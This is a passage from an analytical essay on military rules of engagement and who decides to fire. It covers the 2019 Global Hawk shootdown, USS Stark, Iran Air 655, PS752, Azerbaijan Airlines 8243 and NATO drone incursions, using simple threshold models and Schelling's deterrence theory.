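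The main evidence for Trump's view comes from Jack Keane, a retired general close to the White House. In Fox Business' *Trump called off Iran strike based on Intel community facts*, he said Iran's national leaders were furious with the "tactical commander" who had fired, and that American intelligence had concluded those leaders did not intend the provocation. He was more cautious in The New York Times' *Urged to Launch an Attack, Trump Listened to the Skeptics* (2019), where he said it was unclear whether the commander had gone rogue or acted within his authority. He named Qassem Soleimani, head of the Guards' Quds Force, which runs their operations abroad, among those said to be angry. Vice President Mike Pence told CNN three days after the shot that the administration was "not convinced that it was authorized at the highest levels".

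These public statements are weak evidence for either side. Iran's leaders would probably have claimed the shot even if a local commander had surprised them by firing it, because otherwise they would have had to admit that they did not control their own missiles. Trump had campaigned on ending American wars, so he had reason to call the shot a mistake whatever his intelligence agencies thought. Keane's account is more informative because it concerns what Iranian leaders were saying in private, but he was relaying unpublished intelligence.

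Iran's earlier behaviour suggests a policy of some kind. According to *Iran just blasted one of the US military’s most advanced drones* (Schogol, 2019), the Global Hawk shootdown was the third shot at an American drone in a month by Iran or its allies. The US military said that Houthi rebels in Yemen had brought down an MQ-9 Reaper on 6 June with Iranian help, and that a week later an Iranian missile missed another Reaper over the Gulf of Oman. A single reckless officer could explain that series only if the leaders in Tehran had approved or at least tolerated the earlier shots.

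It is harder to say how far down the authority went. The Washington Free Beacon's *Iranian Commander Bragged of Unilateral Authority to Shoot Down Planes* quotes a 2016 interview in which Hajizadeh described full pre-delegation. He said commanders had planned scenarios and authorised units ahead of time, and asked, when an enemy aircraft was coming in, "why would we be asking permission from someone?" As an example, he said the officer at the missile system "saw, assessed, and struck" an Israeli Hermes drone near the nuclear site at Natanz without consulting him or the general staff. The Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, relied on its own translation and published the interview after the Guards had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, in January 2020. Hajizadeh blamed that shootdown on an error by one of his own men, according to Janes.

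Another senior officer had described much tighter control. The Middle East Institute's *Khamenei's Tight Control over Iran's Missile Arsenal* (2016) quotes Hassan Firouzabadi, who had until recently been chief of staff of the armed forces, as saying that nobody in Iran can fire a missile without Khamenei's direct approval. Even if Firouzabadi meant only ballistic missiles, at least one of the two men was exaggerating, because Hajizadeh said that officers could start firing surface-to-surface missiles, as well as air defences, without an order.

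Hajizadeh's description of the 2019 shot also differs from his general rule. He stressed that the order to fire came only after the drone had entered Iranian airspace, so someone gave an order about this particular aircraft. It could have come from Hajizadeh, someone above him, or the battery commander speaking to his crew. Whoever gave it may have had ten minutes to think, twice as long as the Turkish controllers spent warning the Su-24.

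This evidence doesn't settle who gave the order. The most likely reading is that Iran's leaders had accepted the idea of shooting at American drones, and somebody in the Guards decided to shoot at this one. The leaders could then have been sincerely angry about a shot that their own policy allowed. They might have expected the target to be another Reaper, a smaller and cheaper aircraft, rather than a Global Hawk that had cost the US Navy $110 million. On this reading, Salami and Keane could both have been right, because under a standing permission leaders set the policy and subordinates choose when to fire and at what.

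### The strike that Trump stopped

The missile hit the drone at 7:35 p.m. Washington time on 19 June. At 7 a.m. the next day, the national security adviser, John Bolton, met the secretary of state, the acting defence secretary, the army secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over breakfast. At 11 a.m. the group gave Trump options for a strike. Later that morning he told the Pentagon to prepare one, according to a Washington Post reconstruction that the NZ Herald reprinted. At 3 p.m. he met congressional leaders in the Situation Room, where Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, warned that the president might "bumble" into a war. Bolton expected to be at the White House all night, so he went home at about 5:30 p.m. for a change of clothes, according to a review of his memoir that Reason (2020) quotes.

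The planners had chosen radar and missile batteries as targets. The War Zone cites a Newsweek report that one target was an S-125, an old Soviet-designed missile system that a Pentagon official thought had fired the shot. Iran said it had used a 3rd Khordad, a different system that travels by road. If Iran was telling the truth, the Americans had misidentified the weapon and might have bombed a battery that had not fired.

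Trump called the strike off that evening. The next morning he tweeted that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had told him 150, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Almost every detail of his account is disputed.

The least plausible part of Trump's account is that he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand. The Washington Post put the cancellation at about 7 p.m., two hours before the strike was due. An Associated Press report on PBS put it at about 7:30. The New York Times reported that as of 7 p.m. senior officials were still hearing that the strike would go ahead between 9 and 10, and that Trump called it off within the hour. By all three accounts, he cancelled the strike at least an hour before it was due. One senior official said that aircraft were already in the air, but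 Trump told NBC that they were not and that he had never given final approval. Although he wrote "before the strike", he may have meant ten minutes before some point of no return.

Trump had also probably heard the estimate of 150 deaths before that evening. The Post reported that officials had given him a range with 150 at the high end earlier in the day, before he told the Pentagon to prepare. An administration official told the Times that the figure came from Pentagon lawyers, who had drafted worst-case estimates without allowing for a strike at night, when fewer people would be at the sites. The estimate went to the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, without clearance from the acting defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and White House lawyers took it to Trump.

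Bolton's account supports Trump's reason for the cancellation, though not his account of where the casualty estimate came from. Bolton was furious about the cancellation and called it the most irrational thing he had seen any president do. *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, in The Nation, quotes a passage from his memoir in which Trump says that someone has told him there might be 150 casualties, and objects to "too many body bags" for an unmanned drone.

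Trump had heard other arguments against a strike. Tucker Carlson, a Fox News host, had told him that a war with Iran would end his chances of re-election. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that a strike could endanger American forces and allies in the region, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that sanctions were already working. Keane had reminded Trump that the United States mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to a Politico report excerpted in HotAir's *The Fox News general who "spooked" Trump out of attacking Iran* (2019), Trump kept returning to that tragedy during the evening.

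The United States did respond in other ways. Press reports described a cyber operation against Iran. Trump tweeted on 21 June that he had added sanctions the night before, though officials told the Post that there were no new measures. On 24 June he signed an order imposing sanctions on Khamenei and his office. Pence had said the day before that the sanctions would be a response to both the shootdown and the tanker attacks.

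### Doubt as a way out

Uncertainty about who fired can help both governments avoid a war. The government that was attacked can treat the shot as one officer's error, and the other can leave that explanation unchallenged without apologising for its policy. The Associated Press suggested at the time that Trump was looking for a similar way to avoid war when he called the shootdown a foolish error.

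But Trump's doubts did not stop him from preparing to bomb Iran. He had told the Pentagon to get ready by about the time he spoke of somebody "loose and stupid", and officials described him as supportive of a strike all day. He changed his mind in the evening, either because he paid more attention to the death toll or because of new intelligence about the anger in Tehran. Keane told Fox Business that Trump had called off the strike because of the intelligence. But he told the Times that the intelligence had contributed and that the comparison between killing people and losing a drone had been decisive. The second version fits Bolton's memoir and Trump's own explanation. So the doubts probably made it easier for Trump to cancel the strike and to defend cancelling it, without being the main reason.

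Iran did little to help Trump treat the shot as an error. It could have announced an inquiry or kept quiet, but it claimed credit and pointed to the P-8 it had spared as proof of restraint. Sparing the P-8 showed restraint only if the people firing knew what they were doing. Trump accepted that argument as well. According to the Wikipedia article *2019 Iranian shoot-down of American drone*, he said that the Iranians had the crewed plane in their sights and were "very wise" not to fire. Within a couple of days, he had excused Iran because somebody there had lost control and also thanked it for its restraint. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, but each gave him a reason not to bomb.

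The absence of a crew seems to have mattered more than the doubt about who decided to fire. Trump said on the first day that a man or woman in the drone would have made "a big, big difference". If the Guards had killed the P-8's crew, it is hard to imagine him calling off the strike because of some angry remarks in Tehran. Researchers have since used wargames to test the difference a crew makes.

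### Doubt as a cover

The same uncertainty could let a government order a shot and blame a subordinate if the reaction is worse than it expected. On the public record, Iran did not do this with the Global Hawk. It could in principle have done it privately, by claiming a victory at home while letting American intelligence overhear its leaders complaining about a reckless commander. That would explain both Salami's boasts and Keane's information. But they could also be explained by the leaders being really angry, and there is no evidence that anyone staged the complaints.

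Turkey came closer to the pattern when it belatedly blamed the F-16 pilot for shooting down the Su-24. It could change its account because its rules were secret and arguably left the pilot some discretion. If the government had publicly reserved the decision to fire for the prime minister, he could not have blamed the pilot without accusing him of disobedience.

Disowning a shot protects a state only so far, however. Legally, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. American doubts about the chain of command did not protect Iran's supreme leader politically, either. The day after Pence questioned whether anyone at the highest level had authorised the shot, Trump imposed sanctions on Khamenei.

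Restraint based on doubt can also look like fear to the other side. Bolton warned Iran on 23 June not to mistake American prudence for weakness. In a statement that Crisis Group quotes, Iran's military chief of staff nevertheless attributed the cancelled strike to Iran's "deterrence power" and dismissed the concern about casualties as a pretext. Trump resented the criticism he received at home. According to the reports collected in Axios' *Pivot to confrontation with Iran* (2020), that resentment was part of why he ordered the killing of Soleimani in January 2020. If Keane's information was right, Soleimani was one of the Iranian leaders who had been angry about the shootdown.

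## Wrong shots and missed shots

Turkey and Iran each shot down a military aircraft of a country they were already quarrelling with, so most of the argument afterwards was about who had decided to fire. In other cases, the crew misidentified their target and fired a wrong shot, one that hits something they should have spared. The opposite error is a missed shot, when a crew holds fire on something that is attacking.

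No rule can prevent both wrong shots and missed shots, because attackers and harmless aircraft often behave the same way. An aircraft that flies straight at a warship and ignores the radio may be a bomber, or an airliner whose pilots are busy with their climb. A captain who may fire on that evidence will sooner or later hit an airliner, but if he has to wait for better evidence, he may be attacked before he gets it. Attackers can also copy any behavior the rules treat as innocent. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remarks that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in a civil air corridor if that confused his target.

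### The firing threshold

A simple model shows where a captain should draw the line. Let p be the probability that the contact is attacking, L the loss if he spares an attacker, and W the loss from a wrong shot. If he holds fire, his expected loss is pL. If he fires, it is (1 − p)W, assuming that the shot stops an attacker before it does any harm. Firing is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)W, which means when p > W/(W + L).

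The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Whose costs, and for what | W | L | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing, local costs only | 10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Firing, with the diplomatic cost of a wrong shot | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Firing, with the political cost of a lost ship as well | 900 | 900 | 0.50 |
| Sending a warning instead of firing | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the contact is attacking. With L at 100, holding fire has an expected loss of 50 for both the captain and his government. Firing has an expected loss of 5 for the captain, if his W covers only what the ship itself will suffer, but 450 for his government, whose W includes the quarrel with another state. The captain would therefore fire, while his government would want him to hold fire. They disagree in this way whenever p is between 0.09 and 0.9, so a shooter who bears only the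 local losses fires too readily from the state's point of view.

The third row reflects an objection to that conclusion. Governments also lose more than captains do when an attacker gets through, because a crippled warship can make them look weak or force them into a war. If L grows as much as W, the state's threshold falls back to 0.5, which is still far above the captain's 0.09. But a government that cared mainly about not looking weak could want its captains to fire sooner than they would on their own.

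The model also requires a value for p, and estimating that value is the hard part. Air traffic controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week of July 1988. If one aircraft in 1,775 were an attacker, and the captain saw a sign 100 times as common among attackers as among airliners, p would be only about 0.05. If he instead considered only aircraft leaving an Iranian military airfield during a battle, and thought one in ten of those was attacking, the same sign would raise p to about 0.92. The first value is below the captain's threshold, and the second is above the government's.

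In 1991, the political scientist Scott Sagan described setting rules of engagement for crises as a balance between two dangers. Rules that are too restrictive leave forces exposed to attack, and rules that are too permissive can start an escalation that political leaders did not want. The United States had a disaster of each kind in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months in 1987 and 1988.

### USS Stark holds fire

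On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet missiles as the ship patrolled the central Gulf. The *Stark*, which had not fired a shot, lost 37 of its crew.

The rules of engagement allowed *Stark* to defend herself. The inquiry by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which the US Navy (2018) released with many passages redacted, quotes the orders in force that night. They let a captain act against an imminent threat of attack and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Ships also had to ask unidentified aircraft for their identity and intentions, and take further steps if no answer came. An article from the US Naval Institute quotes Sharp's conclusion that the rules were sufficient for *Stark* to warn the Iraqi aircraft and defend herself.

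The crew had been following the Mirage for some time. The captain, Glenn Brindel, heard about it at around 8:15 p.m. and told the tactical action officer, the lieutenant who ran the ship's defences in his absence, to watch it closely. Brindel went to his cabin shortly before 9. At 9:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send the standard warning, and the lieutenant answered, "No, wait". Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. It launched its first missile at about 9:07. At about the same time, the lieutenant saw the turn, sent for the captain and ordered warnings. The petty officer broadcast two at 9:08, neither in the prescribed wording. The first missile hit a minute later, and the second within half a minute of that.

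By then the crew was hurrying to get ready. The post of weapons control officer was vacant, and the ensign sent to fill it first had to ask the second-in-command, who was sitting at the console, to get up. The technician who operated the ship's last-ditch anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet. The gun stayed on standby throughout. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack", Sharp blamed serious command deficiencies and found that the combat system could have defended the ship if used properly.

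The lieutenant had reason to be calm. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, as the US Naval Institute article points out, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship, and Iraq was "practically an ally". Briefers had told *Stark*'s officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The problem was mostly that the lieutenant put p close to zero, and a more permissive firing rule would have changed little because he saw no attacker. But even a p of 0.01 is about enough to justify a warning, and he refused to send one.

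The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported on a joint American and Iraqi investigation in which the Iraqi pilot said he had felt sure his target was inside Iran's declared war zone, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. American tracking data put *Stark* 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone. If the pilot was telling the truth, the incident involved a wrong shot by Iraq as well as a missed shot by the Americans, and a warning that he was approaching a US Navy ship could have stopped him.

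### Fourteen months of tightening

Within days, Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, said they were on heightened alert but their rules of engagement were unchanged, according to Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). The same New Zealand newspaper report gives the new guidance to warships as "defend yourselves". Iran meanwhile mocked the US Navy as a "paper tiger", and ridicule of this sort raises L for a government.

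The rules were then revised, which another US Naval Institute article calls a direct result of the attack on *Stark*. Crowe later said the revisions clarified authority that captains already had. Commanders were told with new emphasis that they did not have to be shot at before responding, and that protecting their ships was unambiguously their responsibility. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice to airmen, warning that aircraft in the Gulf could be at risk if they ignored calls or behaved threateningly.

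Captains did act sooner. On 18 April 1988, during a day of fighting with Iran, USS *Wainwright* fired at and damaged an Iranian fighter that had ignored repeated warnings and kept closing. But even a warning can endanger people who are doing nothing wrong. On 8 June USS *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight on its way into Dubai, and the pilot obeyed, turned and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised.

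### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the US Department of Defense, one of the boats had fired at the cruiser's helicopter. *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* closed in at high speed, and when two boats turned towards them, *Vincennes* asked for and received permission to open fire. About four minutes after the shooting began, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The Airbus was in the air for seven minutes. The distances below are from *Vincennes*, in nautical miles.

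- 47: the cruiser's radar detected the aircraft.
- 40: she was now calling it on military and civil emergency channels. Someone in her operations room had begun to report an Iranian F-14 fighter.
- 28: she told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that she would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less agreed but told her to warn it first.
- 20: the captain, Will Rogers, held fire, because the contact was giving off no electronic signals that would confirm an attack.
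- 15 to 12: a petty officer reported that it was descending.
- About 10: Rogers decided to fire.
- 8: two missiles hit the Airbus as it climbed through 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died.

The ship's sensors recorded the flight correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found from the data tapes that the aircraft stayed inside its assigned corridor, climbed continuously and transmitted only a civil identification code. The crew misread this in two ways. An operator left the gate of his identification equipment set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew towards the ship, so he probably picked up the military code of an aircraft parked there. A petty officer also reported that the aircraft was descending when his console showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that he had become convinced he was tracking an F-14 and, under stress, misinterpreted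 what he saw to fit that belief.

The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without checking his own console. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men who gave it to him. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time.

The airliner's silence made it look more hostile, but it was weak evidence. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the emergency channel, because they were busy after take-off and talking to two control centres. He also found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. A sign raises p only to the extent that attackers show it more often than others do, and Gulf airliners had many reasons not to answer.

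### What was decisive

The wording of the rules does little to explain why Rogers fired and *Stark*'s officers did not. Both had the same basic permission to fire at a contact that seemed about to attack. Fogarty judged that Rogers's shot was within the rules and recommended no change to them. *Naval Rules of Engagement* (Hayes, 1989), a RAND study by an officer with experience of how the Navy applied its rules in the Gulf, likewise concludes that the rules provide a framework but other factors weigh heavily in the decision to use force.

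One of those factors was *Stark*, which Fogarty listed among the main reasons for Rogers's decision. It does not appear in the released version of Rogers's own list, but one item there is blacked out. Several other things had happened between the two incidents, including the April battle, the arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and intelligence warnings of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Any of these would have made a careful captain raise his estimate of p. So one missed shot followed by one wrong shot fits the idea that guarding against one kind of error produces the other, but cannot prove it. Inquiries also cover only disasters, so nobody knows how many attacks the new readiness deterred or how many other airliners were nearly shot down.

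Senior American officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on his ship's data system, he might not have fired. Crowe doubted both points. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have been decisive.

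Crowe meant this as a defence of the crew of *Vincennes*, but if he was right, they would probably have shot down the airliner even if they had tracked it correctly, because nobody could prove in time that it was harmless. The fault would then lie in the presumption that an unidentified aircraft was hostile.

The timing supports Crist's view. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, which shows that the F-14 label and the silence had not been enough for him. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending toward his ship, which resolved his doubt. But he was also running out of distance, and he might have fired at 10 miles whatever he was told about altitude.

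Rogers's conduct is harder to judge from the official inquiry. Fogarty called it prudent, credited Rogers with delaying the shot, and accepted that the gunboats had left him little time to check what his crew told him. But Rogers had partly brought on the fight with the boats by closing in on them. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, later publicly criticised *Vincennes* as too aggressive, and Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian territorial waters. The American government also had an interest in excusing the shot, and its first account was badly wrong. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Crowe had wrongly announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor.

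The misreading probably led Rogers to fire at a contact he had until then only been watching. It had this effect because he was in the middle of a gunfight and had every encouragement to assume the worst. Consulting Less had not helped, because Less had no usable live data link to *Vincennes*. He could not check the ship's information, and approved a shot at the F-14 its crew had described. Passing a decision upwards brings in someone who may think more about the diplomatic consequences, but it does not correct a false report.

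### Who paid

The Navy treated the two captains differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that Brindel and his weapons officer received reprimands and would leave the service, even though the admiral who decided their case accepted that the attack was unexpected. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody was disciplined after Iran Air 655. Crist had wanted to give the air defence adviser a private letter of censure, but Crowe objected and the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

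One reason for the difference is that *Stark*'s officers had neglected their preparations, while the crew of *Vincennes* made its mistakes under fire. Another is that punishing honest errors might have made the next crew hesitate. But a captain who compares the two outcomes will notice that he can lose his career for missing an attacker and keep it after killing 290 civilians. His private L goes up and his private W stays low, which moves his threshold even further below his government's. Meanwhile, the state continues to bear the consequences of the wrong shot. In 2019, 31 years later, a retired general was still citing the airliner to a president who was about to bomb Iran.

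Only better information reduces both errors at once, and some of it can come from keeping airliners away from places where crews expect an attack. Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist turned it down because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, was already handling the subject. The proposal would have required changes to Iranian schedules as well as American habits, since Flight 655 had clearance for only 14,000 feet on its short flight to Dubai.

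### Flight PS752: ten seconds and no link

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in revenge for the killing of Soleimani, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Hajizadeh, the aerospace commander who had claimed responsibility for shooting down the Global Hawk, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

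In its final report, issued in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority traced the mistake to a mobile launcher that its crew had moved and failed to realign with north. As a result, an aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without an answer. According to the report, procedure required him to hold fire if he could not reach his command.

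On that account, authority to fire was withheld from the operator, so nobody should have fired if the link broke, and the safeguard failed because the operator ignored it. But Hajizadeh had boasted in 2016 that his crews did not need to ask permission, and an operator who believed that might not have taken the written procedure very seriously. It also suited the Guards to blame an operator for breaking a rule. It is unclear from the evidence whether crews had learned to wait for permission or to fire without it.

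In June 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. The team thought the operator had probably acted on his own, but it held Iran's civil and military leaders responsible for the conditions he acted in. They had put their air defences on high alert beside a busy airport and left the airspace open. In terms of the threshold, L would have been very large for a cruise missile heading for Tehran, and the operator could not improve his estimate of p in ten seconds. Closing the airport for the night would have removed the airliners he could mistake for missiles.

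### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

Russia made a similar error on 25 December 2024, when its forces were on guard against Ukrainian drones over Chechnya and hit Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, an Embraer 190 with 67 people aboard. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed at Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Mutalov, in *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024*, expects Russia to argue that its forces mistook the airliner for a drone during an emergency closure of the airspace. The flight recorder showed that the damage occurred several minutes before the closure, so whoever fired did so while the airspace was still open to airliners.

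The excuse would not help Russia much legally anyway. Under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, as Mutalov reads it, a state that uses weapons against a civil aircraft is responsible whatever its forces intended, and an honest mistake can at best reduce the compensation. Russia would also be responsible if a local Chechen unit fired the missile. The state is therefore legally responsible for all of W, even if the crew considered little of it when they fired.

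Russia's aviation agency at first blamed a bird strike. Within days Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russia had caused it. Seven months later Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, complained that the only reply to requests for legal assistance was still that the investigation was continuing, and his government was preparing for an international claim. In October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the aircraft, and promised compensation. In early 2026 Mutalov nevertheless said that Russia had accepted no responsibility, punished nobody and paid nothing.

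Azerbaijan can bring a case under the convention to ICAO's governing council only after showing that negotiations have failed. Either side can then appeal the council's decision to the International Court of Justice. In May 2025, the council ruled that Russia had broken the same ban in the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed above eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the court in September 2025.

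## Announcing the rule in advance as a deterrent

Governments sometimes announce a rule of engagement, hoping that foreign pilots will stay away and nobody will have to fire. Turkey did this in October 2015, seven weeks before it shot down the Su-24, and Poland did something similar in September 2026. An announced rule is both an order to a government's own pilots and a threat to foreign ones, and the threat can fail even if the government's pilots follow the order exactly.

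### Schelling's argument

Russia had reason to doubt that Turkey would carry out its threat to fire. Once a Russian bomber had cut across a corner of Turkey for a few seconds, shooting it down would hurt Turkey far more than ignoring it, and Russia could see this too.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling defined a threat as a declaration that you will do something you would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A sensible opponent doubts the threat unless you have visibly given up the choice. Schelling drew from this the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his methods is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, and to let the other side see that they are. A pilot with standing orders is such an agent. If he will not ask the minister before firing, the intruder cannot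 hope that the minister will back down, and only the intruder can still prevent the shot.

The intruder does not have to be sure that the pilot will fire. Let G be his gain from crossing unpunished, C his loss from a shootdown, and q the probability he puts on a shot. Crossing is worth (1 − q)G − qC to him, so he stays out when

q > G/(G + C).

If G is 5 and C is 50, a 10% chance of a shot is enough to keep him out.

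But a state that binds itself to fire must also fire on aircraft that stray across by accident. Suppose the state loses 5 units when it ignores an incursion and 50 when it shoots an aircraft down, and that without a rule an intruder would cross once a month. If the intruder believes the rule and stays out, the state avoids losing 5 units a month. If an aircraft still strays across with probability a in any month, the state loses 50a units per month on average. The rule is worth having only if 50a < 5, so a must be below 0.1.

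The argument therefore holds only if the intruder knows the rule, believes it, can tell where the line is and what counts as crossing it, and controls his own forces well enough to keep them on the right side.

### Turkey's warnings to Moscow

Moscow almost certainly knew the rule. According to a statement published by the Turkish Embassy in Tokyo, Turkish officials explained it in both capitals, several times "at the highest level", and told the Russian ambassador that Turkey could not be held responsible for another incident. This is Turkey's account, but International Crisis Group also noted that Moscow went out of its way to ease tensions after an early violation, so it had evidently received the complaint. It is unknown whether anyone passed the warning on to the crews in Syria.

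Moscow had less reason to believe the rule. Turkey had let the Russian aircraft of 3 and 4 October go, so when Davutoğlu extended the rule the next day, he was asking Moscow to believe that Turkey would fire next time. The only later evidence that it would was a drone Turkey shot down on 16 October, which had no crew and no acknowledged owner. A Russian planner could reasonably have concluded that Turkey would fire on drones and Syrian aircraft but would only escort Russian aircraft out of its airspace.

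If Colonel Durmuş told the truth in court, that planner was partly right, because Turkey had announced that it had given up a choice that its air force commander still had. Such a bluff can work if the other side believes it, but Turkey's restraint in early October gave Moscow some reason to doubt it. Erdoğan weakened the rule again after the shootdown by saying that Turkey would probably have acted differently had it known whose plane it was.

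Davutoğlu meant his public warning to leave no doubt. "Even if it's a bird flying over the border", he said on 5 October, Turkey would make "the appropriate response". This ruled out any minimum depth or duration for a violation. It also made the threat less believable, because nobody expects an air force to shoot at everything that crosses the border, and an escort back to the border could also be an appropriate response. The foreign ministry's warning to the ambassador was more specific about the response, but it covered aircraft "approaching from Syria in violation of Turkish airspace", which does not clearly distinguish approaching the border from crossing it.

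In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrates the difficulty of enforcing a rule against gradual violations with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no step is much worse than the one before. Turkey's border was clearly defined, but it was unclear which violations Turkey would tolerate. It put up with a radar lock in October, then shot down an Su-24 for a much smaller offence. By Turkey's own figures, the plane had been over its territory for 17 seconds.

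The last premise is also doubtful. Russia blamed the October violations on bad weather and inexperience, which implies that its pilots had strayed from their intended routes. If that was true, a threat could help only by making Russia plan its routes further from the border.

In Schelling's terms the shootdown was a failure of deterrence, since a deterrent threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. It could still have made Turkey's next threat more believable, but there is little evidence that it did. Turkey accused Russia of another violation on 29 January 2016, this time by an Su-34 bomber. Russia denied it, and Turkey protested but did not fire. The known cases are too few to show whether Russian incursions fell after November 2015. If they did, it would be hard to attribute the fall to the shootdown, because Russia had also added fighter escorts and Turkey had become more cautious.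 The January episode is better evidence of the effect on Turkey, which had suffered serious consequences for applying its rule once and did not apply it again.

### The eastern flank: threats and practice

NATO members bordering Russia, Belarus and Ukraine now face a similar problem with drones and missiles. Centrum.cz's *Střela za víc než milion dolarů na dron za desítky tisíc* dates the worst early incident, a drone incursion into Poland, to the night of 9–10 September 2025. It lasted seven hours, according to Just Security, and the drones included Gerberas, decoys that Russia uses to confuse air defences.

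Several politicians took Schelling's approach. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, and President Trump both said that NATO should shoot down Russian military aircraft that entered its airspace. VietNamNet's *Ba Lan nới lỏng quy định bắn hạ tên lửa và UAV* quotes Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, telling Russia "you have been warned". Sikorski presented the decision as already made, but Rutte said that commanders decide "in real time", using intelligence about the aircraft's intent, its weapons and the risk to people below.

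NATO forces have treated drones and crewed aircraft differently in practice:

| Date and place | What came | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 September 2025, Poland | More than 24 drones | Fighters shot down four |
| 13 September 2025, Romania | One Geran-2 attack drone | F-16s tracked it for nearly an hour and did not fire |
| 19 September 2025, Estonia | Three crewed MiG-31s | Fighters escorted them out |
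| 15 September 2026, Lithuania | A suspected Russian drone | Fighters shot it down |
| 23 September 2026, Poland | A crewed Mi-8 helicopter | Poland scrambled fighters; it left after 42 seconds |
| October 2026, off Romania | Two jet-powered drones | F-16s shot both down |
| 20 November 2026, Poland | Three Kh-101 cruise missiles | Nobody fired |

Vesti.bg's *Няма безопасно убежище* (2026), which relays a Newsweek report, is the source for the Lithuanian and Romanian shootdowns of 2026. In it, Lieutenant General Guillaume Thomas, deputy head of NATO's air command, says that the alliance does not hesitate to use fighters and missiles against drones if they endanger people or infrastructure. Even for drones, then, his test is danger, and merely crossing a line does not meet it.

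A year after Sikorski's warning, the Mi-8 flew about 300 metres into Poland from Kaliningrad. It stayed two and a half times as long as the Su-24 had spent over Turkey. Fighters probably could not have reached it in time, and shooting down a crewed helicopter for a 300-metre incursion would have been hard to justify. Still, anyone in Moscow who was testing the warning learned that a short crossing by a crewed aircraft could go unpunished.

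### Poland lowers the bar for identification

On 17 September 2026, Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots to shoot down a fast object if it crossed the border from Ukraine, according to Großwald's *Poland Issues Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for Jet Drone at Border* (2026). The object came down near Yahodyn, 4 kilometres short of the border. A cruise missile covers that distance in about 16 seconds, too little time to find someone who can authorise a shootdown.

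Eleven days later the deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, announced a standing change to the rules for opening fire. Until then, Polish pilots in peacetime had to see an object before they could fire at it. Now "positive identification" from sensors and other data would be enough. Rzeczpospolita's *Dron wleci do Polski?* quotes him as saying that countries usually reserve such powers for war or martial law, and that either the pilot or the operational commander could decide.

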